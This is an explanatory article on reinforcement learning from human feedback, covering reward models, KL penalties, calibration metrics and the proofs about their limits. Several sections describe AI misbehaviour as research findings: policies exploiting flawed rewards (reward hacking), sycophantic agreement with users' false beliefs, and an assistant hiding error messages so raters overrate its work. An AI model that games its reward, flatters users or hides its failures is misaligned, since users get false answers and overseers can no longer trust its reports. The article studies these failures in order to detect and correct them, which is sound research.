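# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and drift in model reliability

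## What RLHF corrects and what the critique says it misses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. A developer asks raters to choose the better answer in each pair a language model produces, trains a second model on those choices to score any answer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Much of the method's appeal is that people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. It has roots in revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn what people want from what they choose. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the standard form of RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They describe it as the primary way companies finetuned language models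 such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat before release.

One critique of RLHF is that it corrects a model's answers without tracking the signals people use to decide when to rely on them. Those signals include the model's expressed confidence, its reports that an attempt failed, and the scores from the reward model. Answers could improve while all of these signals became less reliable, and the reward that training increases would not show the decline.

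### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The language model is called the policy in this setting because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers. It produces two answers, one with the date 1869 and one with 1859. A rater prefers 1869, which is correct. The record passed to the next stage contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not whether the rater looked the date up or guessed.

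The next step turns many such records into a scoring function, the reward model. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write as

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. If the 1869 answer scores 2 and the 1859 answer scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks 1869. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to maximize the probability of the raters' actual choices across all pairs.

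The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so a score has no natural zero, and a score of 2 does not mean that an answer is probably true. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should mostly prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi note that real preferences violate both assumptions. Raters also disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues cite three projects with agreement rates between 63% and 77%, and point out that current techniques treat the disagreement as noise.

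In the last step the developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning to raise its score, with a charge for moving away from where it started:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. E is an average over the training prompts and the answers the policy generates. π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily this difference is penalized. The product of β and KL is the KL penalty.

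This objective has an exact optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Since it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, people often drop it and write π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". π* is the optimum because the objective for any one prompt can be rearranged as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect β·log Z(x), and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

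The optimal policy therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference model gave 1869 a probability of 70% and 1859 the other 30%, and the scores differ by one point as before. The optimal policy answers 1869 about 86% of the time with β = 1, about 95% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. These differences come only from the developer's choice of β, since the rater's evidence about the canal is the same in all three cases. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer.

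That sharpening can be useful. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. But after RLHF, a model's answer probabilities depend on the reward and β as well as on what the reference model had learned, so they may not be a reliable measure of the model's confidence.

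Actual training only approaches the optimum. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the reward model may be unable to fit the preferences or may overfit those it was trained on, and that optimising the policy may introduce further error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, rearranges the formula for π* so that a developer can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumptions.

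### First-order and second-order feedback

The RLHF pipeline uses only first-order feedback, which concerns how good an answer is. This includes the rater's choice and the reward score that later replaces it. Second-order feedback concerns how much to trust that score or the model's own judgement of its answer. Examples are a warning that the reward model was trained on few similar answers and a penalty for claiming 95% confidence in an answer that turned out to be wrong.

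The KL penalty resembles this kind of safeguard, but it grows with the policy's distance from the reference model, whether or not the reward model is accurate at that distance.

Casper and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what human feedback can leave out. Krakovna and colleagues trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers could not tell the difference. They reported accurately enough which attempt looked better, but the feedback gave them no way to say that they could not judge depth.

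"First-order error correction" and "reliability drift" are shorthand for the critique, not established technical terms. Reliability drift here means a change, not revealed by the trained score, in how well confidence, admissions of failure or reward scores track the truth. It can happen during training or between training runs. The nearest term in use is "calibration drift", which *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) uses for overconfidence that comes with longer chains of reasoning before an answer. The paper suggests that RLHF may amplify this overconfidence because raters tend to prefer confident and coherent responses, which creates pressure in training towards high confidence whether or not the answers are accurate.

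"Second-order" needs more care, because it can mean three different things.

Uncertainty can mean the variance of a reward estimate. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If they score an answer at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the average of 2 looks reliable. If they score it at −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5, the average is still 2 but is unreliable. Casper and colleagues review several uses of such ensembles and related estimates, including choosing which comparisons to collect next and keeping the policy away from situations the reward model has never seen. However, models trained on the same raters can share a mistake, so the variance can be small even when the score is wrong.

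In psychology, confidence is a judgement about one's own correctness. In an experiment, a volunteer decides what was on a screen and then rates how sure they are. *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* calls the decision the first-order task and the rating the second-order task. Fleming and Daw, in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, treat the rating as an inference about the quality of one's own behaviour. In a first-order model of confidence, one signal drives both the choice and the rating, so the person has no basis for noticing an error. A second-order model adds a partly independent evaluation that can disagree with the choice.

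Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for that structure in language models. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it its own answers and asked whether each was correct. The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught some errors despite a strong bias towards "yes". Its stated confidence predicted these verdicts far better than its token probabilities did, and its internal activations just after each answer predicted them better still. Among wrong answers that the model went on to revise, the activations gave modest information about which revisions would succeed (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), while stated confidence and the other outward signals gave none. The main findings held in a second, smaller model. These models therefore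 contain some information about their errors that their stated confidence does not reflect, though the experiment does not test whether training could bring it out.

A control loop that decides how much to learn from feedback can also go by the name. An ordinary training step changes the model's parameters θ by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the error. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, multiply that step by a weight w between 0 and 1:

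θ_new = θ_old − η · w · ∇L.

To set w, a monitor tracks features of the learning process, such as how fast the policy is shifting. A slower estimator turns these into a level of trust in the incoming experience, and a regulator applies it. When the researchers corrupted the reward in a reinforcement-learning experiment, average trust fell, levelled off, and then recovered gradually once uncorrupted rewards returned. They tested the scheme on corrupted rewards and misleading labels, not on human preferences between answers, and they make no claim for adversarial settings, where bad feedback may leave no usable trace in the learning process. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a similar device, "meta-trust", which lets an agent suspend, weaken or resume its own learning.

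### Measuring whether confidence means anything

Testing the critique requires measurements, most commonly of calibration. A model is calibrated if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three expressions of confidence: token probabilities, statements such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in another, and ordinary users see only the text, not the token probabilities.

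Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, |B_m| is the number of answers in that bin, N is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers that are correct, and conf is the average confidence.

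Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and assigns 95% confidence to every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, so the calibration error is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. Lowering every confidence score to 70% reduces the error to zero, but the 30 wrong answers still have the same score as the 70 right ones, so the scores still don't help a user decide which answers to check.

The repaired model lacks sensitivity, the capacity of confidence to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The standard measure comes from signal detection theory, and Cacioli (2026) describes it in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. One picks a confidence threshold and records the share of correct answers above it (the hit rate) and the share of wrong answers above it (the false-alarm rate). Moving the threshold from top to bottom traces the type-2 ROC curve. "Type 2" means that the test is of a judgement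 about an answer, not of the answer itself. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that general over- or underconfidence does not affect AUROC. Fleming and Lau (2014) had warned in *How to measure metacognition* that it can affect plain correlations between confidence and accuracy.

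The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average of (p̂ − y)², where p̂ is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The table compares four patterns of confidence for the same 100 answers, 70 of them correct.

| What the model claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
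|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right) and 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 100% on the 70 right answers and 99% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The last row adapts an example from Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. The claims are far too confident, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every error. Calibration faults of this kind are easy to fix, since a developer can relabel the scale after training. Relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both the same confidence score.

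A change in AUROC may reflect only a change in the model's skill at the task, because, as Servajean and Servajean stress, that skill affects how well confidence can be expected to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the task sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual task sensitivity, d′, shows how much of the available information the ratings reflect. The correction requires a task with two possible responses, and Cacioli argues that it fails for free-form questions. He instead measures the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. Of four open-weight models on a trivia benchmark, the most accurate, at 63%, had the least informative confidence.

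Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that ranking the four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by the quality of their confidence. He then found that his automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed when the right name appeared inside a longer sentence. With corrected labels, the two rankings were no longer exact opposites. Before-and-after studies of RLHF run the same risk of scoring errors, because preference training can lengthen answers. Raheja and Pochhi list length hacking, a drift towards answers that score well because they are long, among its recurrent failures.

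### The critique as testable claims

Casper and colleagues gave the fullest early account of what RLHF cannot do. They divided its problems into tractable ones, which could be addressed by improving RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method, though they said the line between the two is not sharp. The problems they called fundamental include that raters cannot evaluate hard tasks well, that models can easily mislead raters, and that policies tend to exploit any imperfect reward.

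The survey lists the two faults closest to this critique as tractable. The first is that a reward model is typically inaccurate on unfamiliar answers, "precisely where the policy will learn to go". The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. The second is the loss of calibration, which the survey covers in its discussion of how a trained model's outputs become less diverse. The survey therefore does not support the strongest version of the critique, that RLHF is structurally unable to keep its signals reliable. It gives more support to the concern that failures may go undetected. Developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. Training and testing then both rely on human approval, so their failures will tend to coincide.

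Stated so that evidence can count against it, the critique comes to three claims.

The reward model becomes unreliable on the outputs that the policy shifts towards during training. To test this, researchers need a more accurate measure of quality than the reward model, and they need to compare the two at several points in training. The policy is over-optimised if its reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison outside RLHF, in which a learned predictor scores proposals from a model in training. The researchers carried out four proposals in each of 60 held-out situations and checked whether the predictor had ranked them in the right order. Early on, a fixed predictor did about as well as one that they kept updating, but the fixed one became less reliable as the model making the proposals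 changed. The researchers could measure true outcomes by running the proposals, which is seldom possible with human preference data.

Preference training weakens the link between confidence and correctness. Casper and colleagues suggest that if confident-sounding answers are more often correct in the original model, the reward model will learn that sounding confident is good and reinforce it in the policy. They also cite OpenAI's report that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration. A fair test would give a model the same questions before and after preference training and measure both calibration and sensitivity. If only calibration worsens, the model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely but still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, whereas a loss of sensitivity means that it separates them less well. Developers publish little evidence on which of these happens. Sanz-Guerrero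 and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they offer the check as an illustration and not a full survey.

The most ambitious claim is that a second-order signal can repair either fault. It is also the easiest to test badly. A fair test needs two training runs that differ only in the added signal, and a measure of success other than the signal itself. The signal also has to do better than adjusting confidence without retraining. Lowering the stated confidence in every answer from 95% to 70% took the calibration error to zero, so a lower calibration error alone would be weak evidence. Better separation of right answers from wrong ones would be stronger evidence, as would a policy whose true quality kept rising along with its reward.

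## What proofs show about learned rewards and confidence

Part of the critique rests on proofs that start from assumptions about how raters choose and how training responds. These proofs show how far a learned reward stays accurate once a policy trains against it, and what happens to the policy's answer probabilities. Most of the results below assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches its exact optimum, neither of which real training has. The proofs are therefore more useful for identifying failures that more data or better optimisation would not fix than for predicting how often failures happen.

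### When one reward can stand in for another

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified if it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. But a reward can rank every single answer correctly and still be unsafe for training, because a language model is a distribution over answers. Suppose three answers to a prompt are truly worth 0, 1 and 10 points, and the reward model scores them 0, 9 and 10, which is the correct order. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a score of 9 and a true value of 1. A policy that picks evenly between the best and worst answers has an average score and an average true value of 5. Moving from the even mixture to the middle answer would therefore raise the score by four points and lower the true value by four.

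Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if a reversal of this kind exists. Write J_r(π) for the average score of policy π's answers and J_V(π) for their average true value. The learned reward and the true one are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_r(π) < J_r(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′),

and unhackable if there are not. In their example a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic scores more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth half as much. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, the two-room reward fails as well. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen every time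 scores 0, yet the kitchen policy is worth twice as much.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies containing at least one policy that stays in the set under every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

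For a single prompt, J_r(π) is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all answers. This is linear in π, so its contours in the space of policies are flat and parallel, and so are those of J_V. Unless the two sets of contours line up and both quantities increase in the same direction, some small step raises J_r and lowers J_V, or the reverse. To rule out such a step, r(y) must equal a·V(y) + b for some positive a, where V(y) is the true value of answer y, so the scores must match the true values apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

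Considering only policies close to the best achievable, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because those sets still have volume. So does the set of policies left by a cap on the KL divergence from a reference model. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an informative reward that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true one.

The theorem shows only that a bad step exists, not that training takes it or how much quality would be lost. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts behaviour with a low score and a high true value that training may never come across, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting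 and then validating the policy before deployment. This gives the critique some support, because an imperfect reward carries no general guarantee, but the lack of a guarantee is much weaker support than evidence of drift would be.

### Small average errors and large losses

A developer can test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training, but a good result may still be misleading. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the true value a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Training error is an average over the answers in the data, while regret depends on the answers the policy goes on to produce.

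A reward model can have a small average error and still greatly overrate a rare answer. Suppose every answer to a prompt is truly worth 0, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it overrates by 10 points. If the reference model gives that answer with probability 0.0001, the average error over the reference model's answers is 0.001 points. If a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between pairs of the reference model's answers to this prompt, there is about an 82% chance that none of them includes the overrated answer.

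The optimal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β). With β = 1 the weights are

rare answer: 0.0001 · e^10 ≈ 2.20; all other answers: 0.9999 · e^0 ≈ 1.00,

so the rare answer gets 2.20/3.20, or about 69% of the probability. The average error in the score, taken over the answers that the policy now gives, has grown from 0.001 to 6.9 points. The KL penalty did apply, at a cost of about 5.7 points, but the policy gained 6.9 points of reward in exchange.

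In this version the shift in probability does no harm, because all the answers are equally good. If the rare answer still scores 10 but is actually 5 points worse than the others, the same shift lowers quality by about 3.4 points, and the reward rises exactly as before.

The policy can tolerate larger errors when β is larger. An answer with reference probability q takes more than half of the probability once its score leads the rest by more than β·log((1 − q)/q), which here is 9.2 points with β = 1 and less than one point with β = 0.1. With β = 2, the 10-point error would have been nearly harmless because the rare answer's probability would have risen to only about 1.5%. A developer who knew the size of the worst error could choose β to match, but the held-out comparisons do not reveal that size.

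In practice, training can reinforce an answer only after sampling it, and a policy may never sample one that comes up once in 10,000 attempts. Collecting new comparisons during training would also expose the mistake soon after the answer became common. The example is a stronger argument against trusting a test on old data than against RLHF with fresh data.

### When the KL penalty fails

A stronger penalty would have contained that one error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a strong enough penalty always exists. They write the learned reward as r = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and consider how quickly extreme values become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than e^(−at) for every a > 0.

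With a heavy-tailed reward no KL penalty is enough. Their proof constructs the offending policy. Suppose the reference model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Build a new policy that exceeds t with probability 10/t and keeps the relative probabilities of the answers on each side of that threshold. The high-scoring answers add at least about 10 points to the average, whatever the value of t, because each is worth more than t and they make up a share 10/t of all answers. The KL divergence is roughly

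(10/t) · log[(10/t) / P(r > t)],

where P(r > t) is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. At t = 1,000 the new policy gives such answers 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000 it gives them once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is about 0.0003. The reward gained stays the same or better while the cost goes to zero. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the same construction has a divergence close to 10 at both thresholds, so the penalty still restrains the policy.

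If the distribution of true value is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference model is also barely better than it. The reward can therefore rise without limit while true value stays almost the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result also applies to language models because a response's score depends only on the finished text.

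Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value do much less harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then rises without limit as β shrinks, provided that it has no upper bound in the first place. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. The factor e^((V+X)/β) splits into e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), so, as long as both factors have finite averages, the policy's answers have the same distribution of true value as if the scores contained no error at all. (An exponential tail counts as light but breaks that condition once β is small.)

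Even in this favourable case, the score drifts away from true value. Suppose V and X are independent standard normal variables. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's answers have an average true value of 10 and an average score of 20. True value keeps rising as β falls, so there is no over-optimisation, but the average score exceeds it by 10 points at β = 0.1 and by 20 at β = 0.05. A developer could still use the score to rank policies, but would increasingly overestimate their quality by treating it as a measure of true value.

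The independence assumption matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but occur only in mediocre answers, those whose true value is within one standard deviation of the mean. In these answers, the errors have twice the spread of true value. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly selects mediocre answers with large positive errors, and average true value stays within the mediocre range.

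To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, though Starling's result on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would maximise Starling's score. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it could have missed higher-scoring sequences.

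So heavy tails seem to be more a risk for future rewards than a property of these two. The catastrophic policies are also only one of several kinds of high-scoring policy, and whether training would find them depends on its dynamics. A developer can rule them out by bounding the reward. But experiments that can measure true quality have still found over-optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains it. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for RLHF's success so far.

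### Raters who see only part of the work

More comparisons would shrink many errors in a learned reward, but not those that arise because raters cannot see what the policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares attempts by their expected value under that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons from this rater, standard RLHF learns how good an attempt looks to someone with the rater's beliefs.

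One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. For illustration, suppose a failed installation is worth −4 points and an untouched machine is worth 0. If the error message is visible, the attempt scores −4. If the assistant suppresses it, the rater sees a silent log. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried gives the attempt −0.4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the score by 3.6 points, although the machine is in the same state either way.

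Lang and colleagues prove that some distortion of this sort is unavoidable whenever the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. Call the average amount by which raters overrate a policy's attempts over(π) and the average amount by which they underrate them under(π). If J_look(π) is how good the policy looks on average, then

J_look(π) − J_V(π) = over(π) − under(π).

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is truly best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, so raters must overrate it more, underrate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating "deceptive inflation". They call the decrease in underrating "overjustification", in which the policy gives up true value to make its good work visible. Their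 example is an assistant that prints a long log the user would prefer not to see, because a rater might take silence to mean that it had done nothing.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs. The researchers consider the second assumption optimistic. The proof does not show how large the distortion is. There would be no distortion if raters knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it, but nobody expects raters to do this. The results also apply to DPO, the variant without a separate reward model.

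This is relevant to the critique because the reward model has no fitting error. It would predict the raters' choices perfectly on any number of new comparisons, as long as the raters saw the same logs. The robotic hand that moved between the viewers and the object is an informal example of the same problem.

A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could do better by looking for a reward that would produce the observed choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that two rewards fit the choices equally well if the difference between them, averaged under the rater's belief, is the same constant for every observation. In the installation example, a successful install looks the same with or without error suppression, so the choices determine only the average value of those two outcomes, not the difference between them. In the example with the long log, the choices are enough to identify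 the true reward.

Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated settings with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF missed the truly optimal policy in all four, while the version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors because of the ambiguity just described. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since the choices there had not fully determined the reward either. Nobody has a real rater's full beliefs in this form, and they offer the experiment as a proof of concept. But it shows that second-order information, here about what the raters could see, can correct some errors that more first-order feedback would not.

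### When training strengthens agreement with the user

Raters who see everything may still prefer the wrong responses. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the exact condition under which optimising a given reward makes sycophancy more common. The formulas below keep β for the weight of the KL penalty, whereas their paper uses the reciprocal of that weight.

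Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the optimal policy, the average of A is the reference model's average of A·e^(r/β), divided by Z, which is the reference model's average of e^(r/β). Subtracting the reference model's own rate of agreement gives

change in agreement = Cov_ref(A, e^(r/β)) / Z.

Cov_ref is the covariance over the reference model's answers. Since A is either 0 or 1, the sign of the covariance depends on which of two averages is larger. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among answers that agree with the user, and m₀ the average among those that correct the user. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the reference model's answers are split between agreeing and correcting. If the model almost always corrects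 the user, there is little agreement to amplify.

When β is large, the comparison depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score, but when β is small, a few very high scores can decide it. Suppose the reference model endorses a false belief 30% of the time. All correcting answers score 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, perhaps because it is unusually warm and well written, so agreeing answers average only 0.3. With β = 2, optimisation lowers agreement to 26%. With β = 1 it rises slightly, to 31%, and with β = 0.5 it reaches 71%. A developer who checked only the lightly optimised policy (β = 2) would conclude that training against this reward reduced sycophancy.

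The learned reward's bias toward agreeing answers comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging the log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer over every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters favor the agreeing answer in most pairings, because a few strong preferences for correcting answers can outweigh many weak preferences for agreeing ones. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, a positive average means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If the model fits imperfectly, this holds only when the bias is large compared with the fitting error.

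They also tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each of a set of factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then compared the average scores. Agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, though the model might not have given these answers without the instruction. They then let a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, at least for this simple form of optimisation.

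Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}.

Subtracting λ divides m₁ by e^(λ/β), and this value of λ makes the two averages equal. In the example with β = 0.5, the penalty is about 0.86 points and agreement returns to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, so the correction changes the rest of what RLHF taught as little as possible. It does not reduce the 30% agreement already present in the reference model.

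Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this exact penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. The method needs a detector that works during training and can identify both when the user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Any real detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may exploit them, just as it may exploit errors in the original learned reward.

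### How a perfect reward produces overconfidence

Most of these failures turn on a gap between the learned reward and true quality. The policy's answer probabilities can become unreliable without any such gap. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a prompt with two possible answers, y and y′, where a share p of raters prefers y. They assume that the reward model fits this share exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model that means

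p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′))).

The denominator is the same for both answers, so e^(r(y)) is proportional to p and e^(r(y′)) to 1 − p. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), and e^(r(y)/β) is e^(r(y)) raised to the power 1/β. Substituting gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

with 1 − p in place of p for the other answer.

Suppose the reference model finds the two answers equally likely and 60% of raters prefer y. With β = 1, the policy gives y 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives y about 98.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, and the lower values in that range exaggerate the majority preference even more.

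Nothing has gone wrong with the reward here. It reproduces the raters' 60–40 split exactly, and further comparisons would only confirm it.

The 60% is the share of raters who prefer the answer, not the probability that it is correct. Raters may prefer an answer because it is clearer, more polite or in line with a common misconception. If the majority's favourite were correct on 60 of 100 questions with this 60–40 split, the policy would put 98.3% on that favourite every time but be right about 60% of the time, a calibration error of about 0.38. The policy's probabilities would be the same if the majority were right on only 30 of the questions.

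Taking the ratio of the two answers' probabilities shows what happens to the reference model's own knowledge:

log[π*(y)/π*(y′)] = log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + (1/β) · log[p/(1 − p)].

With β = 0.1, the raters' log-odds count ten times as much as the reference model's. If the reference model puts 90% probability on the correct answer and 60% of raters prefer the wrong one, the optimal policy puts 13.5% on the correct answer.

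The mathematics alone makes overconfidence likely after preference training, but it doesn't settle whether sensitivity falls. If the reference model gives the possible answers to each question equal probability, a smaller β pushes all the policy's probabilities towards 0 or 1 but keeps them in the same order. The policy becomes more overconfident, but its probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the raters' majorities did. If the reference model's probabilities were already a useful guide to correctness, a small β largely replaces that information with the strength of the raters' preference. Sensitivity then falls if the raters' preference is a worse guide than the reference model was, and could rise if the raters know more.

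The proof concerns the probabilities of whole answers at the exact optimum. It extends to more than two answers if a generalisation of the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices. It does not cover confidence that a model expresses in words.

Slocum and colleagues trace the sharpening to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities. One is the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers, which is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The other is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so a single β sets both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how varied its answers are. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy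 a weight of its own, α:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] + α · entropy(π) − β · cross-entropy(π, π_ref).

The optimum for two answers becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α).

Setting α = β recovers ordinary RLHF. With equally likely answers, p = 0.6 and β still at 0.1, raising α to 0.2 lowers the preferred answer's probability from 98.3% to about 88%, and raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%. The researchers call policies like this last one well calibrated, meaning that the answers match the distribution of raters' preferences.

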